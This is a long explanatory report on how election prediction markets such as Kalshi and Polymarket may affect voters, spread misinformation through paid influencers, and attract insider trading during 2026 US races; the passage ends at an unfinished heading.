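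But this is a theory, and it lacks data on whether donations follow odds. This would be hard to test, since good news about a candidate raises both donations and odds. Kennard (2026), in *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns*, reported that operatives were telling campaigns not to trust the markets. Such warnings may limit the effect on experienced staff, though they won't stop a campaign from publicising flattering odds.

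When the CFTC tried to block Kalshi's election contracts in 2024, it argued that market signals could affect "fundraising, campaign morale, voter preferences, and turnout". A federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the ruling in Kalshi's favour because the agency had too little concrete evidence. Breen notes that the judges left room to change their analysis if there were evidence that campaigns were encouraging supporters to buy contracts, or that prices confused voters about a candidate's viability.

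### Do odds change how people vote, or whether they bother?

Odds could influence voters in two opposite ways. Under the bandwagon effect, people move towards whoever seems to be winning, so raising a candidate's price helps the candidate. Under the complacency effect, supporters stay at home because their candidate looks safe, so raising the price hurts the candidate. The political scientist Andrew Hall points out in Free Systems that a front-runner worried about complacency could secretly buy the opponent's contracts to make the race look closer. A manipulator has to know which effect is stronger, and the two partly cancel out.

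Most of the evidence concerns turnout, and Hall finds it reassuring. The political scientists Enos and Fowler studied a Massachusetts legislative race that had ended in an exact tie. Before the rerun, they told a random group of voters that a single vote could have decided the last election. Turnout barely changed, though it is hard to imagine a stronger message that each vote counts. In large field experiments, Gerber and colleagues sent voters different poll results, which changed their beliefs about how close the race was but had little effect on whether they voted. In Swiss referendums, however, close and heavily publicised polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points.

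Hall consults for a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, but other people ran the experiments, and the results support his view on turnout. They are weaker evidence for his broader view that bandwagon effects are also small, because the experiments measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for. He also argues that election results would swing much more if voters followed whoever was ahead. That is a fair point about general elections, where most people vote for their usual party.

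Probabilities may affect people differently from polls. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) reports a survey experiment that compared forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning with estimates of vote share. The forecasts confused some potential voters and gave people a different sense of how competitive the race was and whether their vote mattered. A reader could easily mistake an 80% chance for a landslide, but when polls typically miss by about five points, it means a lead of only about four, or 52 to 48.

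A small manipulation of the price should also matter little to a voter who reads the odds correctly. Under the same assumption, raising a candidate's price from 55% to 60% implies that the lead has grown from 0.6 points to 1.3, and either side could still win. A manipulator would have to rely on voters who misread the odds, or on headlines about momentum.

The most direct test of how market odds affect voters comes from a survey that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, supported in 2026. Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, reports that seeing the odds shifted voters' views of which candidates were electable. This is close to the second kind of evidence that the appeals court mentioned. But electability is a judgement about how other people will vote, and voters can change that judgement without changing their own vote. The finding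 therefore supports the title's claim about voters' opinions, but it doesn't show that the odds changed how anyone voted.

Electability matters most in a crowded primary, where voters often like several candidates from the same party and many want to avoid wasting a vote. The economist Eric Zitzewitz, who is generally favourable to prediction markets, told Breen that the risk of a false sense of momentum is greatest "at the early stages of a primary". He sees less evidence that probabilities sway swing voters once two candidates are left. Few people are trading early in a primary, so the odds are easiest to move when voters are most likely to care about them. Ibrahim and Zaki's results suggest that newsrooms would ignore most such markets, but a campaign can publicise its own odds without press coverage.

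There is also little evidence on how odds affect voters on election day. Reputable pollsters publish little while people are voting, but trading continues. The finance professor Richard Warr told Breen that second-by-second odds could change behaviour if some polling stations have closed and others are still open. The trader who held up Mitt Romney's price in 2012 continued until the last swing state finished voting, but nobody has shown that this changed any votes.

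Betting could also give people a financial reason to vote. Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, told Levy that a local candidate might urge supporters to bet on the race so that they would turn out to protect their money. He called the idea somewhat abstract, and the incentive would be small. A voter who holds contracts that would pay $1,000 and has a one in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote would gain an expected $1 by voting.

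#### Trust when the favourite loses

Election officials worry as much about what happens after the vote. More than a third of likely voters told the Partnership for Large Election Jurisdictions, a network of election officials, that they would have less confidence in a result that differed from the odds, according to Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026). People are poor at predicting their own reactions, and the question itself prompts suspicion, so the true share may be lower. But market favourites lose about one election in seven, which gives doubters many results to dispute. After Spencer Pratt missed the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles, influencers, some paid by the platforms, cited his odds as evidence of fraud.

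University of Washington researchers who track election rumours began following misrepresented odds in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). Hall expects accusations of manipulation to do more damage than the manipulation itself. In his imagined 2028 race, an unexplained price spike appears on CNN, one party blames foreign money, the other defends the price, and nobody can quickly find out who is right. This could happen even if the spike changed no votes.

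### Don't polls and pundits do the same?

Defenders of prediction markets can reply that voters have always heard who is ahead, whether from polls, commentators or fundraising totals. Campaigns can also commission private polls and release only the flattering ones. Kalshi calls its odds "a complement to traditional polling". It seems inconsistent to let candidates boast about good polls but object when they boast about good odds.

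The reply is largely right about voters. Much of the evidence that people react to the state of the race comes from polls, and there is no evidence yet that market odds influence them more than polls do. A false poll can also be cheaper to produce than a false price in a busy market, and nobody profits from correcting it. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, told Levy that in a liquid market a manipulated price "will snap back, and you'll simply lose money".

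It is less convincing about newsrooms. A reputable pollster publishes the sample size, dates, question wording and who paid for the poll, whereas a market price appears on screen as a bare percentage, and the person who moved it that morning can remain anonymous. An article that quotes 66% at noon will still show that figure if the price is back at 62% by three, so its readers won't see the quick correction that Heaslip describes.

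### How should a journalist quote the odds?

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that reporters should treat odds more like a quote from a source than a reading from an instrument, because the number depends on who chose to trade. They recommend that reporters give the venue, the wording of the contract, the time of the price and the recent trading volume, and say whether the latest move came with unusually one-sided trading. For example, a story might say, "On Kalshi, the contract on a Democrat winning the Senate seat traded at 62 cents at 4pm on Tuesday, with about $40,000 changing hands in the previous day." Reporters often give much less detail. Ibrahim and Zaki could not tie 42% of the odds they found to a specific market, and some of those sentences referred only to betting markets in general.

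Hall would go further and have broadcasters ignore thin markets. In December 2025, a little over $30,000 would have raised the last price of JD Vance's 2028 presidential contract on Kalshi from 30 to 33 cents. Hall thought that market deep enough to report with a warning about uncertainty, but he would not have reported the odds on Ohio's 2028 Senate race, where offers were few and far apart. A strict rule would exclude most congressional races. In August 2026, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that three Senate races (Texas, Maine and Michigan) and one House district in Kentucky had each drawn several times as much money as the next busiest race.

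He also suggests that channels show an average price over a period, weighted by time or volume, instead of the last trade. If someone holds a price at 70 cents for ten minutes and it is 60 cents for the rest of the hour, the time-weighted average for that hour is under 62 cents. When odds move far from the polls, he suggests that reporters look for signs of manipulation before they describe the move as momentum.

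These precautions take little effort, but they may not change what the audience concludes. Ibrahim and Zaki leave open whether readers would trust a price less after seeing how little money was behind it, which would be easy to test in an experiment.

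## Have the platforms and their paid promoters spread false claims?

Both companies have spread false claims, though Polymarket has apparently done so far more often. Its own accounts posted false or misleading claims from late 2025 until at least August 2026. During the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026, both companies were paying influencers who told their followers, without evidence, that officials were stealing the election. Most of these falsehoods served as advertising. Nobody has shown that any of them moved a price, so they matter more for what people believe about elections than for the accuracy of the odds.

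The claims reached the public through the companies' own accounts, affiliates that carry a company's badge on the social network X, and influencers the companies pay to share odds. A company chooses its affiliates and influencers and can drop them, though it doesn't write their posts.

### Posts from the companies' own accounts

In January 2026 Polymarket claimed, in a post headed "JUST IN", that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had advised young people to take a job at Palantir or McDonald's before starting their own business. Bezos replied that he didn't know why Polymarket had made this up. *The “truth machine” is lying to you*, an article in the newsletter Popular Information, traced the post to an interview months earlier, in which Bezos recommended learning the basics at a well-run company and named neither firm.

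Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* collected other cases from the same period. Polymarket claimed that Donald Trump had deported so many people from Minnesota that the state was on course to lose a seat in Congress. The claim seems to have come from a commentator's headline. Polymarket deleted the post, but the Department of Homeland Security had already spread it. Polymarket also announced that Iran's government had "lost control" of Tehran, during a communications blackout that made independent reporting almost impossible. Kalshi suggested that the United States was in "technical talks" with Denmark over buying Greenland. Denmark explained that the talks were about Arctic security, and Kalshi deleted the post.

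Kalshi's spokesperson, Elisabeth Diana, told Axios that the company "rarely" relied on inaccurate sources when moving fast. She contrasted getting perhaps three posts wrong among hundreds with making up news for fun, clearly a criticism of Polymarket, which did not comment. Her description fits the known cases, but nobody has published a count of Kalshi's errors. Polymarket's record has had more scrutiny. In March, *The New York Times* found hundreds of false or misleading posts, but an error rate can't be calculated without the total number of posts.

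Polymarket kept posting false claims after the *Times* review. On August 3 it posted that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would require identification at city-owned grocery stores, although he had said they would not require it. The post drew 19.6 million views, and Polymarket used it to promote a bet on whether he would open such a store by the end of the year. A week later it repeated a White House graphic claiming that American babies receive 72 injections. According to the fact-checkers at PolitiFact, children had been receiving between 12 and 30 before their second birthday.

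Two of the misleading posts were about voting. On the day of New York's mayoral election in November 2025, Polymarket posted that Mamdani's name appeared twice on the ballot. The name did appear twice, because New York lists a candidate once for each party that nominates him, and the Republican Curtis Sliwa was also listed twice. Polymarket left this out, and its post set off a theory that officials had rigged the election. On June 1, 2026, Polymarket gave Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass a 64% chance of winning and added that "tomorrow is Election Day". The next day's vote was a primary, but the odds were for the contest that would end in November.

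### Accounts that carry a badge

In CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026), the Tow Center, a digital journalism institute at Columbia University, found at least eleven accounts that work with Polymarket and present themselves as news services, using words such as "news" or "updates" in their profiles. Most displayed a Polymarket badge, which is available only by invitation from the company. Others, such as @unusual_whales, had no badge but claimed to be partners.

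Together these accounts drew more than three times as many impressions (views, including repeats) as Polymarket's official account. One of them, @NewsWire_US, averaged over 200 million a month. Its claim that Trump was considering eliminating NASA drew more than 20 million impressions, but the administration had proposed deep cuts, not abolition. A post by @unusual_whales said that more than 70% of licensed estate agents had sold no homes in the previous year, but the report it cited put the figure at 5% of active agents.

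The Tow Center's impression counts cover everything these accounts posted, so they measure reach, not how much of the content was false. The investigators gave examples of false claims instead of checking a random sample. They couldn't establish what each partnership involved, and some accounts may receive no money. They found that the false claims were not necessarily tied to any bet, which suggests that the accounts wanted attention and weren't trying to move a particular price.

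Diana told Axios that badges were like bumper stickers, which show loyalty to a brand without making the owner its agent. The comparison is weak because anyone can buy a bumper sticker, but the company has to issue a badge. Kalshi dropped its badges in February, after X changed its promotion rules, and said it wanted to avoid any association with accounts that might move a market. Polymarket kept issuing them.

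Polymarket's own website also published a false claim, according to a second Tow Center investigation in CJR. An AI-generated summary on the site presented a deal between the United States and Iran as done and credited the *Financial Times*, which had reported only that the two sides were getting closer. The summary had apparently drawn on a site in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Polymarket's pages cited that network more than a thousand times, and dozens of the links were labeled with the names of other outlets, such as Reuters.

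### Influencers paid to share odds

Polymarket was already paying American influencers during the 2024 election, according to Fortune (2024). In one week before the vote, it also spent an estimated $269,875 on Facebook and Instagram ads that told people to "trust the markets" and not the polls.

By 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket had enlisted hundreds of influencers, and Semafor reported that the companies were paying them to share odds on everything from sport to elections. Former staff said the rate was up to $500 a post, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026). Polymarket's marketing chief, Matthew Modabber, sent at least $350,000 from a personal PayPal account to creators who promoted its odds without labelling the posts as advertisements. Politico uncovered those payments, which The Block's *Polymarket paid creators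 to stage fake winning bets on dummy sites* also describes. X relies on users to label their own sponsored posts, so any count of them is a minimum.

Some of the paid content was false. Semafor's *Internal videos show how Polymarket trained creators on fake bets* describes a training video in which a Polymarket employee showed creators how to appear to win large sums without placing a real bet.

### The Los Angeles primary, day by day

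All candidates for mayor of Los Angeles ran in one primary on June 2, and the top two would advance to a November runoff unless somebody won a majority. Spencer Pratt, a Republican, had become very popular on X. The last poll by the University of California, Berkeley, and the *Los Angeles Times* had Mayor Karen Bass at 26%, city councillor Nithya Raman at 25% and Pratt at 22%. Yet Kalshi's odds of advancing were 78% for Pratt and 31% for Raman.

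The poll did not justify that confidence. If polls of such a race typically miss the gap between two candidates by 5 points, Pratt had slightly more than a one-in-three chance of finishing in the top two. If they miss by 10 points, which is plausible in a primary with many undecided voters, his chance was about even.

On election night Pratt was in second place, about 40,000 votes ahead of Raman. His lead then shrank with almost every update, as Californian Republicans' leads often do. Democrats vote by post more than Republicans do, and postal ballots take longer to process because officials have to verify them. California also accepts ballots that arrive up to a week after election day if they were postmarked by then. Election scholars call the resulting movement toward Democrats a "blue shift". In the 2022 race for the same office, Bass trailed Rick Caruso, a former Republican, by about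 12,000 votes early in the count and won by about nine points.

Pratt's odds fell much faster than his lead. The table shows the vote count alongside the odds that Gallagher and others reported on Kalshi's news site.

| Date | Pratt's lead over Raman in the count | Pratt's chance of advancing | Raman's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 1 | No votes counted yet | 82% | 26% |
| Wednesday, June 3 | 8.1 points | 54% | 46% |
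| Friday, June 5 | About 33,000 votes | 23% | 79% |
| Sunday, June 7 | 1.1 points | 1% | 99% |

Influencers presented Pratt's falling odds as a sign that the election was being stolen. On Wednesday Mila Joy, who has half a million followers, shared a Polymarket chart of the decline and wrote that officials were "counting votes until SPENCER LOSES". An account called Gunther Eagleman, with 1.7 million followers, shared Kalshi's odds and asked whether California was "cheating to get Spencer Pratt out". Both posts carried a small "paid partnership" label. Popular Information's *The "truth machine" is paying for election lies* identified at least 16 influencers who had spread election misinformation in Polymarket-sponsored posts. Their combined audience was 13 million, though this probably counts people who follow several of them more than once.

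Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, also responded to a post about Pratt's Polymarket odds by asking whether officials were counting "until you get the result you want". Trump called the race "rigged". Raman overtook Pratt on Sunday, and the Associated Press declared on Monday that she had advanced.

#### The minute when Pratt had "zero votes"

The most widely shared claim of fraud started with a delay in Associated Press data. McCullough (2026) reconstructed it for PolitiFact in *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes*. At about 8:35pm on election night, the county added 48,433 votes. The Associated Press's software, which supplies results to many news sites, picked up the votes for Bass, Raman and some other candidates first. For one minute, those sites showed 24,834 new votes and none for Pratt. His 21,870 votes then appeared, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521) had received in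 the same batch.

People took screenshots during that minute. Elon Musk, X's owner, wrote, "They're not even trying to hide the fraud anymore." The Stanford political scientist Justin Grimmer, who investigates fraud claims, downloaded the data feed and found that the update with Pratt's votes came 41 seconds after the first, according to the Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026). Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's senior prosecutor in Los Angeles, was investigating alleged election fraud at the time and also said the claim was false.

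Kalshi had paid to promote the rumour but not to start it. On June 5 the influencer @WallStreetMav asked in a sponsored post whether any Democrat could explain how Pratt had received none of 24,000 ballots.

#### How Kalshi and Polymarket responded

On Friday, June 5, after reporters asked about the posts, Kalshi told several influencers to delete them because they broke its marketing rules. Eagleman's post on cheating disappeared, but Popular Information found others still up, including the one about 24,000 ballots. By Monday, Kalshi had banned its promoters from questioning the integrity of an election. A former employee told NPR that the company had previously let promoters post almost anything.

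Polymarket initially ignored questions from the press. It then told creators that conspiracy posts violated their agreements, but asked them to remove the "paid partnership" label rather than the posts. Popular Information's *Polymarket ends sponsorship of election misinformation* reports that, of the 16 posts it had flagged, creators deleted seven, removed the label from six and left three unchanged. Removing the label may end the sponsorship, but it leaves the false claim in circulation and hides from new readers that a betting company paid for it. Kalshi's response was better, though both companies acted only after journalists noticed.

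In an August letter to the companies, Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner, both Democrats, said some of the same accounts were still posting misinformation as paid partners (Senator Padilla's office, 2026). In July, influencers had shared charts of the falling odds that Congress would pass the SAVE Act, a bill to tighten voter registration, and some added comments that undermined confidence in elections. X forbids paid partnerships on political subjects, but the senators said posts came down only after their staff or the media complained.

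Before the midterms, Kalshi sent its paid partners a memo forbidding them to cast doubt on official vote counts, according to The Straits Times. Partners who claim without evidence that somebody rigged a result will lose their contracts. Read literally, the first rule also covers a partner who has good evidence of a counting mistake, which is odd for a company that promotes itself as a source of truth. But a paid promoter of election bets is a poor person to break such news, and a flat ban is easier to enforce than a rule that requires judging evidence.

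### Why an upset can look like theft

A viewer who takes 78% as a promise that Pratt will advance needs an explanation when he doesn't. Suppose she thought beforehand there was a 2% chance that officials would rig the count against him. If she reads the odds correctly, she gives him a 22% chance of losing a fair count, and his defeat should raise her estimate of the chance of rigging only to about 8%. If she treats 78% as near-certainty and gives him a 1% chance of losing a fair count, the same defeat raises that estimate to 67%.

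Inaccurate odds cause some of the damage even when people read them correctly. If Pratt's true chance of winning was 50%, the market price was too high and made his defeat look more surprising than it was. The defeat should have raised her suspicion from 2% to about 4%, half as much as the market price implied.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told NPR that some people mistake the odds for a share of the vote. To them, a line falling from 54% to 1% during the count looks like votes disappearing. Stephen Richer, a Republican who ran elections in Arizona's largest county, compared this to 2020, when people circulated graphs of Joe Biden's total jumping as officials added new batches of ballots.

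Bettors also have a reason to believe in fraud because the alternative is that they made a bad bet. One user who had backed Pratt commented on Kalshi's site, "Same old California fraud," according to the Miami Herald's *People are betting on elections in prediction markets. Congress is watching*. Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that influencers do better to allege fraud and keep their contracts than to admit that the betting sites were wrong. Semafor asked several influencers whether people who had bet on Pratt should get refunds, since the election had supposedly been stolen, but none replied immediately.

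Rachel Moran, who tracks rumours based on the odds at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP that money gives people "more reason to create these rumors". Her comment is a judgement from experience, not a measurement of how many rumours betting adds. Fortune (2026) reported that some election officials planned to explain to the public that odds are neither polls nor vote counts.

### The odds themselves followed the count

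Defenders can reply that the market was one of the better sources of information that week. On Friday Pratt was still about 33,000 votes ahead of Raman, but traders gave him only a 23% chance. Gallagher suggested that they expected the remaining ballots to come from areas where Raman was stronger. By Sunday Pratt's odds on Kalshi were 1%, though he was still narrowly in second place. Anyone who understood the odds had two or three days' warning that Raman would probably overtake him.

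In *Red Mirage, Blue Shift, Online Cope*, the researcher Renée DiResta (2026) describes how some people claimed that traders were selling Pratt contracts because they "knew" the race was rigged. She calls this a strange theory of prediction markets, since prices are supposed to change as votes come in. To make those sales, traders needed only to know how California counts its votes.

The reply is right about the days after the vote, but it doesn't justify Pratt's 82% odds on June 1, before the vote, when the late shift to Democrats was already predictable. DiResta thinks his supporters confused online popularity with votes, and traders may have made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Kalshi also says that a bet of more than $1 million moved Pratt's odds for only nine seconds, but odds can be wrong even when no large bet distorts them.

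It is hard to say how much the odds added to the fraud claims. Trump and his allies had been alleging fraud in California anyway, and the zero-votes rumour came from a news feed. Without prediction markets, influencers would probably have shared charts of the vote count, as they did in 2020. The companies clearly did add money, by paying people to post about a count in progress, and at first neither had effective controls on what those people said.

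### Do the falsehoods favour one side?

Most of the documented political falsehoods favoured the American right. Polymarket's misleading posts repeatedly targeted Democrats such as Mamdani and the congresswoman Ilhan Omar. The Tow Center found that many accounts with sponsored posts presented news with a right-wing slant. The sponsored claims of fraud in Los Angeles all supported a Republican. Donald Trump Jr. has invested in Polymarket and advises both Polymarket and Kalshi.

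The cases that journalists found show a slant, but they aren't enough to measure it. Nobody has checked a random sample of sponsored posts. Popular Information searched for claims that Democrats were stealing one election, so it was bound to find mostly right-wing accounts. A Democrat would rarely be in Pratt's position, because late-counted ballots usually help Democrats. The companies have also paid commentators on the left, including Harry Sisson and Brian Krassenstein.

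Attention-seeking could produce much of the pattern without any political plan. X's most engaged political users have rewarded stories about stolen elections, and influencers get paid for posts whether or not they are true. Several of the most widely shared falsehoods, such as those about estate agents and Bezos, helped neither party, and the one about NASA did not flatter Trump. Trump appeared alone in 22 of Polymarket's 47 election advertisements in the final week of the 2024 campaign, but he was also the favourite on the site.

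Slanted advertising doesn't imply slanted prices. In Los Angeles, traders were selling Pratt's contracts for a cent while paid influencers were insisting that he had really won.

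## Can bettors profit from false information, inside knowledge or a disputed ruling?

Bettors have made large sums from what looks like inside knowledge, and some have been paid after disputed rulings on events that many people think never happened. Profiting from a planted story is possible in theory, but no clear case in an election market seems to have come to light. Inside knowledge usually makes the odds more accurate, while a false story makes them wrong. When a ruling is in doubt, the odds can stop reflecting how likely the event is, because traders start betting on what the judges will decide.

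### Buying, planting a story and selling

A trader could spread a falsehood to move a price, whereas paid promoters do it to get attention. Suppose a candidate's contracts trade at 40 cents on Kalshi. The trader buys 10,000 at an average of 41 cents, publishes a fake poll showing the candidate ahead, and sells at an average of 49 cents to people who believe the poll. After Kalshi's fees, the profit is about $456.

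If nobody believes the poll, the trader holds contracts that cost almost 43 cents each, including the fee, and are worth 40 cents. The trader would lose about $269 on average by keeping them until the election. The scheme therefore makes money on average if traders believe the poll more than about 37% of the time.

Spreading a fake poll is cheaper than pushing the price up with purchases, since other people do most of the buying. But the trader needs enough of them bidding at 49 cents to sell at that price. An obscure House market may have bids for only a few hundred contracts, while a famous race attracts people who will check whether the pollster exists.

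In August 2026, a 21-year-old man published fake polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada under the name of a made-up firm, Median Strategies. Several news organisations reported the Los Angeles figures as real. The figures favoured Mayor Karen Bass, who promoted them on social media. After the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the hoax, many people assumed it was an attempt to rig the betting. The man said in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public that he had placed no bets on those races. He had earlier called the polls "a short-term social experiment". Kalshi examined his account and found no related bets. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, which is weaker evidence because people can trade anonymously on its main exchange.

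Kalshi's spokesman said that the markets "barely reacted at all" and called them a filter for misinformation. He gave no prices to support this, but it is plausible. The test was easy, though, because the poll favoured Bass, who was already the favourite on Polymarket in June. A fake poll showing an unexpected leader in a district with no other polls would be a harder test.

A successful hoax would be hard to spot, because the person who sold at the peak price would look like someone who had guessed well. It might also distort the price for longer than a large purchase would, because traders who believe the story won't bet against the new price.

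### Betting on a poll before it comes out

A trader can also profit from other people's reaction to a real poll. A campaign worker in the South told NPR (2026) that an unreleased poll by an outside firm showed the worker's candidate far ahead in a tight race. The poll didn't match the campaign's own numbers, and the worker doubted it. But one market had the candidate behind by double digits, so the worker and some colleagues bought contracts before the poll came out, expecting it to move the odds.

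More often, the worker believed the tip. The worker would compare an unreleased poll with the odds on PredictIt or Polymarket and buy if the poll looked better for the candidate. Because the information wasn't public, the worker told NPR, "it's almost foolish not to bet on it". The worker said such bets were common in that campaign and in later ones. This is one anonymous person's account, and the staffers' winnings were in the thousands of dollars, but the temptation exists in any campaign that pays for polls.

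Kalshi now checks its users against federal records of campaign staff, and by July 2026 it had blocked dozens of them from betting. At least one person in those records still managed to trade on a race they were working on, according to NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races*. The check can't catch a staffer's friend, or a pollster's employee who isn't in the records. Polymarket had investigated "dozens" of bets on the midterms by late October and referred at least two cases to the CFTC, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Neither company's figures measure how common insider betting is, since an investigation is not a finding of guilt.

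#### The Times/Siena bets

The most prominent accusation of the midterms came three days after the vote, when *The New York Times* reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged a trader's large, profitable bets on the Nebraska and Michigan Senate races. The trader had backed candidates before the release of polls that favoured them. Bets made about an hour before a Times/Siena poll came out earned more than $77,000.

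Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, traced the trader's other activity and found a long history of large, risky bets. The trader kept the contracts until Election Day instead of selling when the polls came out, and bet on Michigan while Times/Siena was still polling there. Deposits also appeared to match $153,000 of bets placed on Kalshi on the Nebraska race after its poll was public. Two experts who reviewed the findings said they did not strongly suggest wrongdoing.

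Holding the contracts until the election is weaker evidence of innocence than it sounds, because someone who had seen a good poll early might reasonably think the candidate was still underpriced after the price jumped. The Michigan bet is stronger evidence of innocence because there was no finished poll to leak, although someone could have seen partial results.

The timing is also more likely to be a coincidence than it seems. If a race has 20 polls in its last month, one hour in 36 falls just before a poll. Among hundreds of large bets, some will be placed in those hours by chance, and the profitable ones will look suspicious. The accusation seems unproven on the published evidence.

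### Soldiers, strikes and pardons

Government secrets can be worth far more to bettors than polls, because some reveal how a contract will settle. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On April 23, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with using classified information about the operation to make about $409,881 on thirteen Polymarket trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes this as the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

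Suspicious bets also preceded the American and Israeli attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. Six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million from a contract on a US strike by that date, paying as little as 10 cents a share, according to *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026). One account made about $553,000 after placing its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

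Another trader won about $300,000 by betting on President Biden's pardons. In OPB's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026), Joshua Mitts said the odds of this happening by chance were "virtually zero", but that the trader could have had the information without being an insider. An official and someone who overheard that official would leave the same trading record.

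### How common are suspicious bets?

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective searched its records of settled Polymarket markets for long shots, which it defined as bets where one account spent at least $2,500 within an hour on contracts costing an average of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win no more than 35% of the time. Overall, 14% of the 66,425 long shots won, compared with 52% of those in markets on military action.

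The Collective also grouped political markets by who decides the outcome.

| Who decides | Long-shot bets | Share that won | Accounts that won at least 90% of their long shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution, such as an army or central bank | 8,658 | 27.6% | 18% |
| One politician, such as what a president says | 422 | 14.7% | 14% |
| The public, mostly in elections | 11,438 | 23.5% | 11% |

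The Collective uses the last row as a baseline because few people can know an election result in advance. Accounts with near-perfect records were more common in markets where a small group decides the outcome, as one would expect if some of them belonged to insiders. But an account that made one lucky bet also has a perfect record.

Another problem with the 52% figure is that many of the winning bets depended on the same few events. In the markets on the American strike on Iran in June 2025, 19 long-shot bets, worth $164,292, all won because of one decision. Eight accounts made $1.8 million between them. The Collective also found that long shots placed in the last twelve hours before military markets closed usually won, and saw this as another warning sign. But part of that pattern comes from the markets' rules. A market on whether a strike will happen by a certain date closes early only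 if the strike happens, so every Yes bet in a market that closes early wins. Some winners may also have copied other bettors, since traders run programs that look for apparent insiders and follow their bets.

Even so, insiders are probably part of the explanation. Prices jumped hours before the June strike, which relied on decoy bombers. Four of the eight winning accounts had picked the right side at least 99% of the time and sold almost nothing before the payout.

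Mitts and Ofir used a broader test on trades from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each trader's position in each market on its size relative to other traders' bets, its size relative to the trader's own bets, its profitability, its timing and how one-sided it was. They flagged 210,718 positions, of which 69.9% won, and estimated the unusual profits at $143 million. They consider this a minimum because the test misses positions under $500 and insiders who keep their bets small.

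The win rate is less striking than it looks, because profitability was one of the criteria for flagging a position. The researchers also acknowledge that a flagged bet may be one side of a hedge or a coincidence. If the estimate is right, the profits came to about 0.25% of the $54.4 billion wagered on Polymarket by mid-March 2026. That would be a small loss for the average trader but a large one for those on the other side of the Iran bets.

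*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, applied a stricter standard and identified only 1,950 of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts as possible users of non-public information. It also reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. Such contracts suit insiders because the public may expect an event without knowing when it will come. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the Collective found that a Yes share cost an average of 10 cents when the contract named a single day and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would earn $9,000 on the single day and about $1,300 on the longer period.

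Election contracts are less exposed. Campaign staff may know what a poll says, but they don't know how millions of people will vote.

### Can a more accurate price be less trustworthy?

In *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?* (2026), the law professor I. Nelson Rose counts insiders' bets among the advantages of prediction markets. He writes that anyone who wants to know what will happen should let the people who are going to make it happen place big bets. He also calls the idea "ethically repulsive".

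When bettors trade on a military secret, an accurate price is part of the harm because the other side can see it too. An hour's warning of an air strike is far more useful to the people under attack than to most readers. Senator Richard Blumenthal called Polymarket a potential "honeypot for foreign intelligence services", according to Michigan Public (2026).

Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and insiders who know the answer place 10 of every 100 orders. The other 90 orders are evenly split between buying and selling. If the event is going to happen, a market maker receives 55 orders to buy and 45 to sell, and if it isn't, the numbers are reversed. A buy order therefore raises the estimated chance to 55%, and a sell order lowers it to 45%, so a market maker who sells for less than 55 cents or buys for more than 45 cents will lose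 money on average.

Ordinary traders then lose 5 cents every time they buy or sell. Some will leave, which raises the insiders' share of the remaining orders and widens the gap further. Dubach argues in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the loss of liquidity offsets the accuracy gained from an insider's trade. That seems plausible for contracts on military action but is less convincing for presidential elections, where insiders know little and trading is heavy.

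When a price jumps without any news, people who only read the odds can't tell whether the buyer is an insider, a wealthy supporter of the candidate or someone about to publish a fake poll. An insider's trade makes the odds more accurate, but readers who have seen several unexplained jumps have good reason to doubt the next one.

### Betting on something you control

Some bettors can influence the outcome they bet on. In 2025, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, was running far behind in his campaign for re-election. As Levine (2026) recounts in *Kalshi Found Some Insider Traders*, the investor Bill Ackman publicly suggested that Adams buy contracts on Andrew Cuomo at about 15 cents and then drop out, which would raise the contracts' price. There is no sign that Adams made the trade.

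At 15 cents each, $150,000 would buy a million contracts on Cuomo if enough people were selling. If Adams's withdrawal then raised the price to 25 cents, Adams could sell them for a $100,000 profit, whether or not Cuomo went on to win. The price before the announcement would have been a reasonable forecast for a race with Adams in it, but the bet would have given him a reason to leave.

Candidates who bet on themselves to win have a better incentive, since they already want to win. Kalshi fined several candidates for doing so in April 2026. Such bets can still create a false impression of momentum, and the economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that election markets can become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Betting against oneself is more dangerous, as it is in sport, because any candidate can lose on purpose.

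People can control the outcome more easily when a market asks a narrower question. According to Michigan Public, the exchanges caught George Santos, a former congressman who had bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address, and Donald Trump's teleprompter operator, who had made money by betting on what the president was about to say. Markets on one politician's words or actions made up 40% of Polymarket's political markets in the Collective's data, but they drew an average of about $80,000, compared with $1.9 million for markets decided by the public. Their small size limits what anyone can win, although $80,000 may still tempt a person on a government salary.

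### Who decides what happened?

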